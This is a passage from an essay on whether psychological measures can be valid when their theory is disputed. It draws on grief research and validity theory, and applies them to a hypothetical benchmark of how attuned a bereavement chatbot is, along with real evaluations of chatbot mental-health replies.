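| Depressed, then improved | 21 (10.2%) | 2.02 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Chronic depression: high throughout | 16 (7.8%) | 1.16 | 1.77 | 1.65 |

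Only about one person in nine showed "common grief", the pattern that most theories treat as normal. Eight people (3.9%) showed delayed grief, which 76% of the clinicians and researchers in an earlier survey had believed to be real.

The same figures are a real example of a misleading average. Weighted by group size, the average depression score across the five groups rose from 0.01 before the death to 0.24 six months after it, then fell to 0.04 a year later. Only 22 of the 185 people in these groups followed that pattern of becoming somewhat depressed and then recovering.

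Bonanno and colleagues used interviews from before the death to check an explanation many theorists would have given for resilience, that the resilient people were in denial or had never been close to their husband or wife. The resilient group had not rated their marriages worse than the grieving groups had, and interviewers had not found them colder or less at ease with other people. They also reported some yearning and other grief symptoms at six months, so they did feel the loss. The people with the worst marriages were mostly in the group whose depression lifted after the death. Without the earlier interviews, researchers could easily have mistaken this group for resilient people and concluded that people who stay calm after a spouse's death had been unhappily married.

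After the death, people with chronic depression looked much like people with chronic grief. But a third of the 48 people in these two groups had been depressed before it.

The study is a limited test of the stages because it tracked depression rather than the order of disbelief, anger and acceptance, and people could have gone through several stages before the first interview at six months. Bonanno and colleagues acknowledged that their cutoff for depression was partly arbitrary. Using other cutoffs moved some people between patterns but did not change which earlier characteristics were associated with each pattern. Avis and colleagues cite another study in which wellbeing swung back and forth after a loss rather than moving in stages. Together, these studies make a single normal course of grief very unlikely, although none of them measured how many people felt the five reactions in order.

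### When grief becomes a disorder

The Yale team had designed its interviews to test criteria for prolonged grief disorder rather than the stages of grief. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual at the time, the DSM-IV, did not classify grief as a disorder because it considered grief an "expectable and culturally sanctioned response" to a death. Prigerson and colleagues wanted to show that some grief was harmful enough to need a diagnosis.

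The researchers had no accepted standard for who had the disorder, so they built one. They started with 22 possible symptoms and data from 291 participants. They dropped six symptoms that revealed little about how severe a person's grief was, and four whose relation to severity differed between groups. Loneliness, for example, was related to severity differently in widowed people than in other relatives. They then scored everyone on the remaining 12 symptoms and chose the threshold that best matched the interviewers' judgements about who had the disorder. Agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

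Finally, they compared 4,785 possible diagnostic rules with this threshold. The best rule required yearning plus at least five of nine other symptoms, such as numbness, bitterness and difficulty moving on with life. It identified everyone above the threshold and wrongly included almost nobody below it. This close agreement was partly to be expected, because the rule and the threshold used the same symptoms.

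The more important test was whether the diagnosis predicted later harm. The researchers followed 215 bereaved people who, 6 to 12 months after the death, did not have major depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or generalised anxiety disorder. Seven of them had prolonged grief disorder. At a second interview, 12 to 24 months after the death, four of the seven (57%) had suicidal thoughts, compared with 10% of the others, and five (71%) had difficulty with everyday tasks, compared with 36% of the others.

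The 57% is only four people out of seven. The full diagnosis also requires that grief already impairs a person's life, so it is not surprising that it predicted later impairment. A larger comparison avoids this second problem by counting people who met the rule for symptoms alone, whether or not their grief impaired them. Of 242 people, 28 met that rule 6 to 12 months after the death. They were 4.4 times as likely as the rest to have suicidal thoughts later, 3.2 times as likely to have a poor quality of life and 1.7 times as likely to have difficulty with everyday tasks. But this comparison included people with depression and other disorders, which could explain some of the difference. Together, the two analyses are fair evidence that the diagnosis identifies people who will do badly, and weaker evidence that grief itself is the reason.

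Bonanno, Wortman and Neimeyer, who had all published evidence against a standard course of grief, co-authored this work with Parkes, who had helped devise the four phases of mourning. They could agree on the diagnosis because it depends only on the severity of grief, its duration and its effects, not on reactions coming in any particular order.

People still disagree about how long intense grief can last before it signals a problem. In 2007, the Yale researchers suggested that people with high scores after six months might need further evaluation, because the average negative reactions had peaked by then. But the timing of an average peak is weak evidence about whether any one person needs help. The researchers had better evidence in 2009, when fifteen people who met the rule for symptoms in the first six months but not afterwards showed no clear increase in later problems. With so few people,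 the data were still compatible with anything from a fifth of the usual risk of another mental disorder to twelve times that risk. Donna Schurman, a grief counsellor quoted by The Washington Diplomat, objected to any suggestion that grieving should end at six months, because the loss is permanent even though grief fades.

The diagnosis has since entered both major manuals, in different forms. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* recounts that the American manual, the DSM, first listed a version of it as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization then included it in the ICD-11, its classification of diseases, and the DSM-5-TR made it a full diagnosis. The ICD-11 requires at least six months to have passed since the death, and the DSM-5-TR requires at least twelve for adults.

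The required symptoms differ too. The ICD-11 requires longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, plus any one of ten other reactions, according to *ICD-11 Prolonged Grief Disorder Criteria* (Eisma, Rosner and Comtesse, 2020). This is far looser than the 2009 requirement of yearning plus five of nine other symptoms, so the 2009 evidence does not automatically apply to the ICD-11 criteria. In *Valid ICD-11 PGD Scales and Structured Clinical Interviews Needed*, O'Connor, Larsen and colleagues (2020) called for new questionnaires and interviews with properly tested cutoffs.

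Eisma and Schmitt (2024), in *ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief symptoms and quality of life*, compared the two definitions by surveying bereaved adults twice, six months apart. Symptoms under both definitions were associated with poorer quality of life at the time. But after the researchers adjusted for how people were doing at the start, only the ICD-11 symptoms predicted quality of life six months later. More studies like this could show which definition better predicts who will still be struggling, but they can't settle how much risk justifies a diagnosis. That requires weighing the harm of a strict rule, which leaves some people without treatment, against the harm of a loose one, which tells others that their mourning is an illness.

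## Can a measure be valid if its theory is disputed?

Researchers gathered evidence for prolonged grief disorder while psychologists still disagreed about the stages of grief. The disagreement hindered them little, because the diagnosis doesn't depend on the order in which grief reactions occur. A measure can therefore remain valid when a theory it doesn't rely on is disputed.

A benchmark for attunement can't easily avoid the disputes about attunement, because they concern what it is supposed to measure. How much this matters depends on what makes a measure valid. Psychologists have variously held that a measure is valid if a network of related predictions about it has been confirmed, if there is a good argument for using its scores in a certain way, or if the attribute it measures affects the scores.

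### A web of predictions

An employer who tests job applicants can compare their scores with how well they later do the job. A psychologist measuring anxiety has no such definite standard, because a psychiatrist's opinion of a patient is also only a fallible sign. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that in such cases a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of lawlike relations that a theory predicts between the construct, other constructs and things people can observe. To explain what anxiety is, a psychologist has to state what causes it, what goes with it and how anxious people behave.

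In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but almost not at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition.

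Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to estimate rough limits on how much of a test's variation reflects its construct. The square of the correlation between two scores gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and the researcher has defined creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's variation has nothing to do with creativity, which leaves an upper limit of 84%. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit is 0.60², or 36%. The upper limit depends on the definition, because a researcher who considers knowledge part of creativity has no reason to subtract the 16%.

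Disputes about theory matter most when a prediction fails. Suppose the company with the bereavement chatbot predicts that users of a higher-scoring version will feel less lonely after three months, and they don't. The benchmark may not measure attunement, or the theory may be wrong that attuned replies reduce loneliness. The study may also have rested on a false auxiliary assumption, such as that people used the chatbot often enough for it to make a difference. The result alone can't show which of these explanations is correct.

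When a prediction fails, earlier evidence can help show whether the theory or the benchmark is at fault. The failure counts mainly against whichever has the weaker record in independent tests, but a new benchmark and a disputed theory both lack much of a record. Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who changes the theory or the test after a failure to check the new version on fresh data. Without that rule, a researcher can explain away any result, as clinicians did when they decided that calm patients must be in denial.

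They also wrote that "public validation is impossible" unless the users of a test accept much the same theory. For example, if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking other people and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. The maker of a test therefore has to state the theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and those who reject it have to validate the test again for their own definition.

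### Claims and decisions

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) kept the network but broadened validity into a judgement about how people use scores as well as how they interpret them. He named two main threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as the company's benchmark does if every message names the feeling outright. It can also be too broad, so that scores partly reflect something else, such as the length of a reply.

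People can disagree about what contaminates a measure. In Messick's example, skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that a council of American mathematics teachers had adopted. Similarly, practical advice contaminates a measure of attunement if attunement means naming the user's feeling, but it is part of the construct if attunement means giving the user what the feeling calls for. Statistics can show that advice affects the ratings, but they can't settle whether it should affect them.

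Michael Kane, an expert on educational testing, developed a procedure for this approach in papers from 1992 and 2013. The evaluator writes down every inference between a test answer and a decision, then examines the evidence for each. The main inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. In the bereavement example, scoring goes from a reply to its rating. Generalisation goes from the average rating on 200 messages to the likely average on all messages of that kind, and extrapolation goes from that likely average to conversations with real mourners. The decision is whether to open the service.

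This lets an evaluator narrow a claim until it no longer depends on the disputed theory. "Most bereaved readers preferred the replies of version B" barely depends on a theory of attunement. "Version B is more attuned" requires a definition, and "version B is attuned enough for mourners" requires a value judgement as well. The risk is that a company will advertise a stronger claim than the one it defends.

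Psychologists still disagree about whether a test's social consequences bear on its validity. Messick said they do, because the values a test serves are tied to what its scores mean. But he didn't think every bad effect makes a score invalid. Suppose users of the high-scoring chatbot see their friends less. If the judge mistook flattery for attunement, and the flattery kept people at home, the benchmark is flawed. If the replies really were attuned, the score may be valid, and the company has a policy problem rather than a measurement problem.

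Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objected that "validity" had come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it. Separating them helps in practice because a company then can't present evidence for one as evidence for the other. They are harder to separate when the construct is normative, since calling a chatbot "attuned" already recommends it. But much of this dispute is about terminology, because the company has to answer both questions whichever side is right.

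### An attribute behind the score

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Bathroom scales measure weight because a heavier person presses harder on the spring. Their readings also correlate with height, but they do not measure height.

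On this definition, validity is a fact about the world rather than a judgement about the evidence. A test is valid if the attribute exists and affects the scores, whether or not experts agree on the theory, so a test of something that doesn't exist is invalid even if all the experts agree. The company's benchmark might already be a valid measure of attunement without anyone being able to show it, but that doesn't help the company, which has to decide now.

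The definition also excludes some familiar measures, such as those of socioeconomic status. Income helps make up a person's status rather than being an effect of it. If attunement is also just a name for a bundle of separate skills, the score of 82 may be a useful index of those skills, but no single attribute causes the ratings.

AI developers can test the causal part of this definition more directly than psychologists can. They could train one copy of a chatbot to notice feelings that users only hint at, and another to write longer, warmer replies, then see which change raises the score. If only the second does, the benchmark has failed. If the first does too, the score at least responds to one skill that many people would include in attunement. The experiment still wouldn't show that a single attribute underlies everything people call attunement.

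### The case for networks in AI

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares these accounts and recommends Cronbach and Meehl's. He argues that the causal account assumes too much about language models, because nobody has shown that they have reasoning or morality as internal attributes rather than behaving in ways that resemble them. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but he finds no mechanism that robustly corresponds to anything as complex as reasoning.

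If defenders of the causal account say that an ability is nothing more than the behaviour, they can offer only a pattern of correlations, which the nomological account already offers. Doing well on questions about what other people believe doesn't cause a model to do well on logic puzzles, so the two can only be correlated.

Freiesleben objects that Kane's approach requires evaluators to justify their inferences from a score but gives them little help in working out what the construct is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network, so the two approaches are compatible. Freiesleben agrees that evaluators will need more of Kane's approach once the legal and ethical effects of scores become the main concern. Those effects are already the main concern for a chatbot that talks to mourners.

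His main example is reasoning. Evaluators start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which treats reasoning as a weighted combination of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and relates it to other abilities, such as working memory. They then build a benchmark for each task and check that its questions are representative, that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and that it predicts any real-world outcome it is supposed to stand for. Finally, they combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check across many models that it rises with working memory and, in his illustration, is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

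If the results don't fit, Freiesleben thinks evaluators should often suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. They can also revise the network, but this changes what "reasoning" means. He points out that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas evaluators can easily run another benchmark on the same model.

### A construct without an agreed network

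The advice to suspect the benchmark first makes sense for reasoning because psychologists have tested their theory of human reasoning for decades. No theory of attunement has a comparable record. Suppose evaluators score 30 chatbots, and the attunement scores correlate at 0.7 with how often a chatbot names the user's feeling and at 0.1 with how often it offers suitable practical help. An evaluator who thinks attunement means naming feelings will take this as evidence that the measure is valid, while one who thinks it means giving people what they need will take it as evidence that the measure is not. Testing more chatbots would make both correlations more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

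Each evaluator can still publish a network and say that the benchmark is valid relative to it, as Freiesleben does for reasoning. A reader then knows what the score means and can reject it. But the score has to be reported with that qualification every time, and a description like "attuned, if attunement means naming feelings" is hard to use in advertising.

The two evaluators can do better by looking for predictions that their theories share. On almost any account, a reply attuned to one user shouldn't be equally attuned to another user with a different problem. So they could shuffle the replies among the 200 messages and have the judge rate them again. If the average barely falls from 82, the judge is rewarding replies that would sound kind to anyone, and both evaluators should reject the benchmark.

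Psychologists found a similar fault in tests of empathy. Many studies had measured empathy by how well people could predict a stranger's questionnaire answers after observing the stranger briefly. Cronbach and Meehl report that a mathematical analysis showed the scores depended on how the predictor saw people in general, so they weren't evidence of skill in reading a particular person. The analysis gave psychologists good reason to distrust the scores, however they defined empathy.

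Evaluators can rule out many bad measures even when the underlying theory is disputed. But they cannot say without qualification that a remaining measure is valid, because the remaining measures may differ on exactly the predictions where the theories conflict.

A network borrowed from human psychology may also fail to fit language models. Models with more training may be better at both reasoning and recognising emotions, even if the two are unrelated in people. An evaluator would then find a correlation that the human theory rules out, even though both benchmarks were sound. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may differ from the human one. But if changing the network changes what "reasoning" means, an evaluator who changes it can no longer assume that the public will understand the word correctly.

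### Human tests for machines

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should stop evaluating models with tests made for people and develop tests specific to AI. They point out that nobody would conclude a robot arm was dead because a heart rate monitor attached to it read zero. Psychologists calibrate a personality test on a specific human population, and the scores may not mean the same thing outside that population.

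Similar scores from people and language models don't show that a test works for both. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, human averages are near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. Psychologists score some questions in reverse, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. A model that answers 4 to every question scores 4 on the ordinary questions and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

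Sühr and colleagues recommend testing for measurement invariance instead. In their simplest model, a person's answer X to a question depends on a hidden trait ξ:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is a constant, λ (the loading) is how strongly the answer reflects the trait, and ε is noise. Measurement invariance means that people or models with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If α or λ differs between humans and models, the same answer can indicate different levels of the trait.

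One study compared published human results with answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which took the same 60-question personality test 100 times. The table gives the loadings for one statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which the test's makers intended as a sign of open-mindedness.

| Trait | Loading in 470 people | Loading in 100 runs of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
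| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's answers to this question but only 6% of the variation in GPT-4's (calculated by squaring the loadings). Sühr and colleagues conclude that the question can't measure a language model's personality.

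The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The human loadings come from differences between 470 people, whereas the GPT-4 loadings come from random variation between runs of one model. If one person took the test 100 times, the small changes in their answers probably wouldn't follow the five traits either, even if the test described that person well. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 questions because the model answered each of them the same way in every run. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute, and add that varying the answers in other ways, such as telling the model to play different characters, didn't produce invariance either.

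Freiesleben gives the best reply to their wider argument. When a company says that its model can reason, people take the word in its human sense and expect the model to do other things that good reasoners do. Evaluators should therefore start from the human network, because it describes what the public will expect. If the model doesn't meet those expectations, the evaluators have learned that the word is misleading. A test built only for AI might measure something real and still give people false expectations if its makers called that thing "reasoning".

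Sühr and colleagues partly agree. They write that a claim to measure a trait with a clear human counterpart must make sense within the networks established for humans. Evaluators can follow both pieces of advice by taking the hypotheses from human psychology, writing new questions for models, and checking whether the expected relations hold.

The objection is also weaker against some measures of attunement. A personality score describes whoever answers the questions, so it matters whether a model has a personality. But a mourner's report of feeling understood describes how a reply affected them, and a chatbot may have that effect whatever is going on inside it. The company needs evidence about the model's inner traits only if it claims that the chatbot is attuned in the way a friend is.

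### Well-being scales that pass the checks

Psychologists who study well-being have worked with a disputed normative construct for decades. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes how these psychologists usually validate a questionnaire. They define what they want to measure, check that the answers to different questions correlate as expected, and check that the scores fit what else they know about people's lives. Alexandrova and Haybron consider this sound in principle, but they object that in practice psychologists concentrate on the statistics and avoid the theory.

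One example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to rate five statements about their lives. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, the scores correlated at 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active they were and how inclined to direct their own learning. *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale*, a blog post, adds that the scale correlated at 0.62 to 0.68 with two older single-question measures. These results suggest that the scale measures something fairly stable about how people judge their lives, but they don't show that judging one's life favourably is the same as living well.

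The dispute over theory matters when two measures give different answers. In a global survey, people's evaluations of their lives tracked material prosperity more closely, while their reported feelings tracked things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers preferred life evaluations because they correlated more strongly with income and good government. But as Alexandrova and Haybron point out, this assumes that a good measure of well-being should correlate strongly with both. If well-being consists of pleasant feelings, it may depend less on income than policymakers expected.

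Statistics can also distort a measure while researchers are building it. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a 20-item mood questionnaire, includes "alert", "attentive" and "determined", but not joy, sadness or peace of mind. Its developers began with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to remove those that added little information. But a word that adds little statistically can still name an important feeling. Similarly, if developers of an attunement benchmark kept only the criteria that separate chatbots well, they might drop an important one that rarely applies, such as noticing a hint that a user is suicidal.

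Alexandrova and Haybron propose also checking a measure's normative validity, meaning whether it respects what is important about the construct. They ask psychologists to discuss this at least briefly when validating a scale, and to count it against a measure if no theory of well-being treats what it measures as important. This test is easy to pass. Many theories give some weight to feeling understood, so most attunement benchmarks would pass, including ones that rank the same chatbots in opposite orders.

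According to Alexandrova and Haybron, psychologists answer that building theories of well-being is worthwhile, but that they aren't trained to do it, so it is safer to stay close to reproducible results. They can also reply that PANAS measures mood well, and that the mistake lies with people who use it to measure well-being. This is a fair defence of the questionnaire, but it leaves the problem to whoever chooses to use it.

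In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks that the field needs more rigorous statistics. He complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Better estimates would expose scales that mostly measure something else, and AI evaluators need them too. But they couldn't settle the disagreement between life evaluations and feelings, because researchers still wouldn't know which set of correlations a measure of well-being ought to show.

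### What thermometers can and can't teach

The history of the thermometer gives some hope that a measure and its theory can improve together. As Cronbach and Meehl tell it, people first judged temperature by touch. They then found that a column of mercury rose when things felt hotter, that different observers got the same reading, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later used the motion of tiny particles to explain why mercury expands when heated. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed.

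The philosopher Hasok Chang examined this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Alexandrova and Haybron draw on Chang and other philosophers to argue that scientists settle a concept and the procedure for measuring it step by step, using each to correct the other. Scientists didn't need a finished theory of heat to build a useful thermometer, so a disputed theory is no reason to give up on measurement. Evaluators could similarly refine a measure of how often chatbots recognise hinted sadness.

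The comparison with thermometers fails for the part of attunement that depends on values. Consistent readings at melting points were a good reason to trust a thermometer over touch, because everyone wanted to measure the same physical quantity. A judge that counts emotional words would also give more consistent scores than a group of mourners, but that consistency is no reason to think mourners need emotional words.

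Intelligence testing is an example of how easily a value judgement can enter during this process. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the first users of Alfred Binet's scale trusted it because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists believed the test, and they treated the score as a statement about "an important quality". The accumulated correlations could justify trusting the test over the teachers about what a child could do, but they couldn't establish how important that quality was.

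The company also can't always trust a benchmark over the people it is meant to serve. How cold something feels to the hand is only evidence about its temperature, but a mourner's sense of being understood may be part of what the company is trying to provide. If a reply scores 95 and most bereaved readers feel that it ignored them, the company can't dismiss their reaction as physicists dismissed the feeling of cold. The readers might still be mistaken about what is good for them, for instance if they prefer flattery to help. But the company would have to show that by arguing about what a chatbot owes to someone in mourning, and more regular scores wouldn't supply that argument.

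## Who decides what counts as desirable behaviour?

An evaluator who wants to score attunement first has to decide what it is, and can't do so from data alone. In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot late at night. Her mother's funeral was yesterday, everyone has gone home, and she keeps picking up the phone to tell her mother how it went. One version of the chatbot replies, "You must miss her so much, and the house must feel very empty tonight." Another says, "That sounds lonely. Is there someone who was there yesterday you could ring?" A third asks, "What would you have told her?"

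Attunement could mean naming the user's feeling, or giving her what someone with that feeling needs, which here is probably company. It could also mean following her lead, since people have often been wrong about what mourners need. All three definitions are defensible, but they rank the replies differently.

| Definition of attunement | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the feeling | Sympathy | Suggestion | Question |
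| Giving what the feeling calls for | Suggestion | Question | Sympathy |
| Following the user's lead | Question | Sympathy | Suggestion |

Combining the definitions doesn't produce a winner. The average ranks are equal, because each reply comes first, second and last once. A majority vote among the definitions produces a cycle, in which sympathy beats the suggestion on two of the three definitions, the suggestion beats the question on two, and the question beats sympathy on two.

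A trial wouldn't settle the disagreement either. If the suggestion led more women to ring a friend, that would count as attunement only to someone who already defines attunement as giving people what they need.

The dispute over COMPAS, which Jacobs and Wallach used to illustrate rival definitions of fairness, has the same structure. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a program labels 80% of the future reoffenders high-risk, and 80% of the people it labels do reoffend. In the first group it labels 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of those who won't reoffend. In the second it labels 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of those who won't reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk if they belong to the first group.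 People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether the program is fair, because they define fairness differently.

### Why such disputes last

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes about words are both rational and endless. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points, judges or season. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction and another in spin, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. The supporters all saw the same games but disagree about which qualities matter most.

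On Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders. New circumstances can also unpredictably change what counts as an achievement. People who use the word know that others use it differently, and have some sense of why. One of his examples is democracy, which can mean above all that voters can remove a government, that anyone can rise to lead, or that citizens constantly take part.

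Gallie added two conditions to distinguish essentially contested concepts from confusion, in which people use one word for two things. All sides must look back to the same original example, and their rivalry must plausibly help develop what was good in it. Evaluators could check for a shared example by asking people on each side to pick conversations they consider outstandingly attuned. If they pick the same conversations but disagree about what makes them good, they are arguing about one concept. If one side picks a therapist's interpretation and the other picks a neighbour bringing soup, they would do better with separate terms and benchmarks.

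Gallie asserted rather than proved that no argument could end such disputes, and he admitted that none of his real examples fitted his conditions perfectly. He also thought that people could change sides for good reasons. Someone who defines attunement as naming feelings might reconsider after watching mourners tire of being told how empty the house must be. So even when a concept is contested, an evaluator still has to define it and consider evidence about it.

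### Claims that mix facts and values

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova calls a claim "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and at least one of its terms is defined by a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. "Attuned chatbots make mourners less lonely" is also a mixed claim.

One way to remove the value judgement, based on the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to turn the claim into a conditional: "If attunement means naming feelings, then attuned chatbots make mourners less lonely." A scientist can test this without endorsing the definition. Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which definition to test. Scientists could adopt their community's definition, but members of a community disagree. They could test every definition, but the list has no natural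 end, since some traditions take well-being to be knowledge of God or a meditative state.

Scientists could also leave the values to philosophers or voters. But value judgements come up throughout a study, and scientists know things that bear on them. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know how growing up in an institution affects orphans. Despite these objections, the conditional claim remains an honest way to report a result, but it doesn't settle which chatbot a company should release.

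Alexandrova worries especially that researchers may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may not notice that they have made a value judgement at all. As an example of the latter, she quotes a British Treasury economist who said, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She recommends that researchers state the value judgement openly, then check whether the result holds under rival definitions. If it doesn't, they should consult the people concerned.

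### Four levels from word to score

An evaluator has to find where a value judgement enters the measurement in order to state it openly. The political science paper *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides measurement into four levels. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this scheme to AI, using text that demeans social groups as its main example.

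| Level | Demeaning text | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the word | Any text that demeans any group | Any way of being in tune with someone |
| Systematised concept: the definition chosen | Certain patterns, such as likening women, people over 40 or disabled people to animals, objects or diseases | Naming the user's feeling |
| Indicators, with the procedure for scoring them | Annotators count the patterns in each output | A judge rates how well each reply names the feeling |
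| Scores | The total count | 82 out of 100 |

The levels help people see what they are arguing about. If the list of demeaning patterns omits slurs, the fault is in the definition, but if annotators overlook patterns that are on the list, the fault is in the procedure. Adcock and Collier start validation from the systematised concept and set aside disputes about the background concept, so evidence of validity shows only that the scores fit the chosen definition.

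In a 2024 version of their paper, Wallach and colleagues wrote that AI researchers appear to go straight from the background concept to the measurement procedure. The definition then exists only in code and annotator instructions, where users and members of affected groups can hardly challenge it.

Adcock and Collier also argue that a definition has to stay within what people already mean by the word. Attunement, for example, can't be defined as "replies of more than 100 words". But researchers shouldn't claim that the word itself rules out every definition except theirs. They should justify their choice by the purpose of the study, and their definition needs to be longer than one sentence.

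Measuring behaviour can still involve value judgements after the definition is settled, so an evaluator who takes a definition from someone else can't treat the rest as engineering. Wallach and colleagues add up the demeaning patterns, so likening people to vermin counts the same as likening them to furniture. They also discuss whether to employ sociolinguists, members of the groups in question or crowdworkers as annotators, who may well differ in what they recognise as demeaning.

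### Letting the developer decide

A developer can choose its own definition and publish it, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes more detailed guides, called taxonomies, to good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated evaluation scored a new version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version. For emotional reliance, the figures were 97% and 50%.

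A published definition at least lets critics see what to object to. But these percentages measure compliance with OpenAI's own taxonomies, which it also used to train the model. They suggest that the training worked as OpenAI intended, but can't show that its intentions were right. For example, according to its account of how it optimises ChatGPT, OpenAI has decided that the chatbot should help a user think through the question "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but shouldn't answer it. Many people would agree, but others expect a good adviser to give an opinion.

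Publication deals with only one of Alexandrova's two dangers, because the company has noticed its value judgements but still imposes them on its users. It also has a commercial interest in choosing a standard that its product can meet.

### Letting experts decide

OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies, rated real ones or gave advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these clinicians took part in the comparison between the two models.

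The company doesn't correct the figure for chance either, and the correction could be large. If clinicians called half of the replies desirable, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance. Agreement of 71% to 77% would then be 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they called 80% of the replies desirable, two of them would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the same figures would be only 9% to 28% of the way.

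Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters or from error. Agreement ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI) to 0.30 for active listening.

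On boundaries, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist said that only replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional, had earned a high mark. The more lenient one first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and the third cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help. They had understood the task but had different ideas of a good reply, much as the three definitions of attunement differ.

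Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common these outlooks are in the profession. The version of the intraclass correlation that the researchers used also counts raters as disagreeing when one is consistently stricter, even if they rank the chatbots in the same order. The researchers may also have misread some of the scores. They describe 5 as the best score on every quality, but they take the strict psychiatrist's averages above 4.7 on two ratings of harm to mean that this psychiatrist saw the most harm. If 5 is the best score, those averages mean that this psychiatrist saw the least harm.

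Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement. They studied VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The clinicians' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and an LLM judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

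All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark. They had trained with its scoring guide, and the researchers gave them feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The guide specifies what to look for, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, whereas the three psychiatrists had to settle many such questions for themselves. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap in agreement comes from the guide.

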